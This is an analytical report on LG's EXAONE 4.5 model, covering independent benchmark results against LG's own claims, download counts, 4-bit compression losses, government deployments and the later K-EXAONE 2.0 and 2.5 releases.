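Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into its Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 averages ten benchmarks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest score at the time, 51. EXAONE 4.5 scored 30.2, twice the median for open-weight models of similar size, in data from 27 April 2026 that Dataconomy republished.

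K-EXAONE had scored 32 in January, when it was the only model in the open-weight top ten from outside China and the United States, according to The Korea Times. If the Index did not change between January and April, EXAONE 4.5 came within two points of a model seven times its size. This supports LG's claim that the two are close on text, with evidence from tests LG did not choose.

LG and Artificial Analysis ran four of the same tests.

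| Test | LG | Artificial Analysis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5 | 79.4 | −1.1 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 62.6 | 58.0 | −4.6 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 50.6 | 49.3 | −1.3 |
| τ²-bench, telecom (tool use) | 73.0 | 78.1 | +5.1 |
| Average | 66.7 | 66.2 | −0.5 |

Dataconomy prints the GPQA score as 794 per cent, but LLMBase's *EXAONE 4.5 33B*, which uses the same data, has 79.4. On the telecom test, the gap is about six of the 114 tasks, smaller than its standard error of 5.7 points. The agreement makes it unlikely that LG inflated its text results. All four tests consist of text, so they can't be used to check LG's visual results.

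LG reported only one programming score, 81.4 on LiveCodeBench, which uses contest problems. Artificial Analysis gave the model 20.5 on Terminal-Bench Hard, where a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer, and 28.0 on SciCode, which takes its problems from scientific research. Both tests are harder than LiveCodeBench for every model, so the low scores alone don't show a weakness, but they do show that the 81.4 is a poor measure of how well the model handles longer work.

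EXAONE 4.5 generated 150 million tokens over the whole Index, compared with a median of 23 million for open-weight models of similar size. At the highest total speed Nvidia measured on H200 processors, 6,427 tokens a second, generating that output would take about six and a half hours, and the median output would take about one hour. The comparison is a little unfair because Artificial Analysis compares reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, which write much less. Still, users who pay for processor time can expect long answers.

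In October Artificial Analysis gave EXAONE 4.5 an Index score of 13, against a median of 8 for similar models. The score was lower than in April because the firm had replaced several of the tests with harder ones, so the two figures are not comparable. The October figure is also weak evidence by itself, because the firm marked it as an estimate and its page for the release showed no Index score on 24 November.

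By December 2026 EXAONE 4.5 was well behind the leading open-weight models. K-EXAONE had been slightly ahead of it in spring, but Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs K-EXAONE* lists K-EXAONE at 22 on version 4.1.1 of the Index and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B at 52 on the same version.

### Research papers and user reports

Korean benchmarks published after April tested LG models other than EXAONE 4.5. *NOLLI* (2026) has 7,500 puzzles in English and Korean. EXAONE 4.0 solved 25.1 per cent of them, Qwen3.5-27B 44.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 84.9 per cent. Mid-sized models did much worse on puzzles that require working with the parts of a Korean syllable. Korean script groups letters into syllable blocks, and tokenizers usually don't split the blocks into letters. EXAONE 4.5 would be interesting to test on these puzzles because its tokenizer stores whole sequences of words as single tokens. EXAONE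 4.0's score can't substitute for that test, because LG changed the tokenizer and retrained the model.

*KLEAR* (2026) tested K-EXAONE and two other Korean models, A.X K1 and Solar Open, on 287 Korean questions. All three come from teams in the Proprietary AI Foundation Model project, which may be why the researchers picked them. *KLEAR* did not include EXAONE 4.5, although that model's licence expressly allows evaluation.

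The model's page on Hugging Face, where LG publishes the weights, also shows evaluation results that a contributor proposed adding as "community evaluation results". These are almost certainly copies of LG's own results rather than independent tests, because the scores for GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2026 and MMLU-Pro are identical to those on LG AI Research's model card.

Users have reported problems more often than measurements. On LG AI Research's discussion page, a user named airborne7 described a low acceptance rate for tokens drafted by multi-token prediction, which switching to the uncompressed model did not seem to "rescue". One user's result doesn't refute LG's claimed speed-up of 1.5 times, since acceptance varies with the text and the software.

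### Downloads

In late July 2026 LG AI Research's collection page listed about 279,000 downloads of EXAONE 4.5 over the previous month. By 21 August the monthly figure had halved to 138,651.

| Version | Monthly downloads, late July |
|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.5, 16-bit | 279,000 |
| EXAONE 4.5, 4-bit (AWQ) | 23,900 |
| EXAONE 4.5, 8-bit (FP8) | 5,190 |
| EXAONE 4.5, for llama.cpp (GGUF) | 3,890 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, 16-bit | 29,900 |

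The figure for the older model comes from LG AI Research's *LG's First Open-Weight Vision-Language Model for Industrial Intelligence*. EXAONE 4.5 had over nine times as many downloads as EXAONE 4.0, but fewer accounts had marked it as a favourite: 177, against 281 for EXAONE 4.0, which had been out nine months longer.

These counts measure file requests, not the number of people using the model. An automated test that downloads the model 100 times a day would add 3,000 downloads a month, while a laboratory that downloads the weights once and uses them all year would add one. Hugging Face also can't count copies that people pass on or keep on an internal server. A few heavy users stopping could explain much of the fall between July and August.

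Download counts for the 4-bit version are unstable. Its own page listed 42,385 monthly downloads on 28 July, while the collection page listed 23,900 at around the same time. The counts show that people and machines downloaded the model often, and more often than its predecessor, but they don't measure how many organisations use it or what they use it for.

### Compressed versions and software

LG AI Research recommends two 40 GB A100 processors for the 4-bit version instead of four. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so this version rounds each weight to the nearest one. Each group of 128 weights has its own scale, which keeps the 16 values close to the weights they represent. The method, activation-aware weight quantisation (AWQ), also reduces rounding errors in the weights that multiply the largest inputs, because those errors affect the model's output most.

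LG measured what the rounding cost on ten visual tests.

| Test | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 78.7 | 77.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| MathVista (mini) | 85.0 | 84.3 |
| MathVision | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| WeMath | 79.1 | 79.4 |
| LogicVista | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| CharXiv (reasoning) | 71.7 | 70.3 |
| BLINK | 68.8 | 68.0 |
| K-Viscuit | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| KRETA | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Average | 77.3 | 76.0 |

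Nine of the ten scores fell, and the average over all ten fell by 1.3 points. The largest loss, 3.4 points on MathVision, is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the five tests behind LG's headline, the average fell from 77.3 to 75.9, still above the 73.5 LG reported for GPT-5 mini. LG left out OCRBench v2 and OmniDocBench, where the model has to copy text exactly. Those two results would matter most to someone who wants to use the smaller version for invoices or contracts.

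Other people have compressed the model too. The 20 GB version by haanjack had 14 downloads in a month. haanjack labelled it with version 1.1 of LG's licence, although EXAONE 4.5 uses version 1.2.

Software support is broad but was uneven at first. LG's model card lists vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. In August the SGLang instructions still directed users to a modified copy of SGLang that an LG contributor maintained, and one user had asked for help after failing to build LG's branch of vLLM. Nvidia's *EXAONE* covers tools for converting the weights and training the model further on H100 processors.

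The model also runs on South Korean chips. FuriosaAI's *EXAONE 4.5* gives instructions for running the 8-bit version on four of the company's RNGD cards. In this setup, the vision encoder and the attention projections, which compute queries, keys and values, stay at higher precision.

No company seems to host the model for others to use, however. Artificial Analysis' *EXAONE 4.5 33B (Non-reasoning)の知能、性能、料金の分析* notes that it has no public API, which would let programs send requests to the model on someone else's servers. Anyone who wants to use EXAONE 4.5 therefore needs suitable processors. This probably limits casual use at least as much as the licence does, and the licence makes the problem harder to fix because a hosting company would be using the model commercially.

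### Two government services

*LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (Kwon and Seo, 2026) reports that by the end of July LG had deployed EXAONE 4.5 in the AI version of the interior ministry's safety-report service and in the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety's AI system for reviewing new drugs. Kwon and Seo do not describe what the model does in either.

People use the safety-report service to tell the authorities about hazards such as damaged roads, often with a photograph. A vision-language model could identify the hazard, draft a description and suggest which office should deal with it. The task would suit EXAONE 4.5 fairly well because the pictures are ordinary, the text is Korean and an official can correct mistakes. Judging whether the model works would mean comparing how often it picks the right office with how often staff did so before its introduction.

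Drug review is harder because an application can run to many thousands of pages of trial reports, with results in tables and graphs. EXAONE 4.5 gets about half the questions right on AA-LCR, the long-document test, and it transcribes documents less accurately than its closest rivals. A reviewer could use it to find a passage and then read the original, but should not rely on it to copy a dose from a scanned table.

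The drug project also seems to have been unfinished in September, when Kim Mi-jeong (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원 "엑사원 외부 공급 계획…프런티어 모델 도전 병행"* that LG was still refining a language model with the drug ministry to support the ministry's reviewers. LG was using Data Foundry, a system that generates large amounts of synthetic training data with less help from specialists. The article does not name the model, so it is unclear whether it was EXAONE 4.5. Either way, "applied" in July need not have meant that reviewers were relying on it every day.

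### K-EXAONE 2.0 and the third phase

On 31 July LG released K-EXAONE 2.0, its entry for the second round of the government's project. The model has 750 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the first K-EXAONE, and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Its licence is Apache 2.0.

Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 AI 모델 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* that K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 70.1 on 24 benchmarks that LG ran itself, up from 63.3 for the first version. LG's strongest claim was about long texts. The model scored 94.4 on OpenAI-MRCR and 89.6 on a Korean long-text test, compared with 71.5 and 83.6 for GLM-5.1, a Chinese model. It scored only 14.2 on a banking test of tool use, though GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 scored lower. K-EXAONE 2.0 also supports French, Italian, Portuguese and Polish, which EXAONE 4.5 does not.

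K-EXAONE 2.0 is a language model, and NVIDIA's documentation lists EXAONE 4.5 as the vision-language model in the family. This fits LG's April plan, which put the full expansion to images in the project's third phase. K-EXAONE 2.0 is also too large to replace EXAONE 4.5 for small users. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take up 1,500 GB, more than ten H200 GPUs can hold.

LG announced on 18 August that K-EXAONE had passed the second evaluation and entered the third phase. Park (2026) reports in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"* that Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research, conceded that the improvement over the first round might look gradual. Lim called the larger size a necessary step and argued that small models alone could not close the gap with the big technology companies. That argument helps explain why LG announced no successor of the same size to EXAONE 4.5.

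### The industrial models of September

At its next event after the third phase was confirmed, the Talk Concert in Seoul on 14 September, LG concentrated on specialised models for industry rather than on vision for K-EXAONE. The one closest to EXAONE 4.5 is EXAONE Omni-Inspect, which finds defects in components from camera images. Nam (2026) reported in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that the model can keep working without retraining when a factory changes its products or processes.

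In April, LG had proposed checking products on an assembly line as one use for EXAONE 4.5. Nam says the new models are based on EXAONE but does not specify which version, so Omni-Inspect could contain LG's vision encoder or a completely different one. LG gave no error rate for Omni-Inspect, though a factory would need to know how many faulty parts it misses and how many good ones it rejects.

The other models do not depend on vision. EXAONE Tabular predicts future values from tables of numbers, and LG claims an 85 per cent cut in the time a factory needs to adapt to a product change. EXAONE Discovery screened 420,000 substances in a day for LG's cosmetics company and picked out one that might help prevent hair loss. LG says this usually takes 22 months, but a substance picked this way still needs testing to show whether it works. A fourth model, EXAONE Business Intelligence, is for finance.

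LG plans to sell such products outside the group, either on the customer's own machines or through an API. Kim Mi-jeong reported that LG's strategy chief, Kim Yu-chul, admitted K-EXAONE still trails the leading global models and promised better training data and stronger tool use in the third phase. The report did not list image input among the improvements.

### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the model due in January

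On 9 November LG presented K-EXAONE 2.5, a version of K-EXAONE 2.0 with eight more weeks of development. LG described it as a model for checking its training methods before the third phase, and opened a free API to developers, companies and research institutes. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (Hwang, 2026) gives LG's own scores on three tests of agents, models that plan and carry out tasks with tools.

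| Test | K-EXAONE 2.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (office tasks) | 74.6 | 74.9 | 71.6 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 78.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 59.2 | 58.4 | |

If these hold up, LG had caught up with two recent Chinese models on this kind of work. LG also said that a combined score over 24 measures had risen by more than 70 per cent, which is harder to interpret. The July average was also over 24 benchmarks, but a 70 per cent rise from 70.1 would give 119, which is impossible if each test has a maximum of 100. LG must have used other tests or another way of combining them, and Hwang's report doesn't explain which.

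Hwang does not mention image input for K-EXAONE 2.5. Lim said LG aimed to complete the third-phase model by January 2027 and promised frontier-level performance, but Hwang reports no commitment to image input for that model either. Since April, the expansion had depended on the third phase, so the January model is the first real test of that plan. By early December, LG had not announced that the model would accept images.

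LG also kept EXAONE 4.5's licence unchanged while it opened up K-EXAONE. On 24 November, Artificial Analysis still listed EXAONE 4.5 under version 1.2 of the non-commercial licence. By then, a start-up could build a product on K-EXAONE 2.5 for free if it was willing to send its data to LG's servers, but it still needed a separate agreement to run the smaller EXAONE 4.5 on its own.
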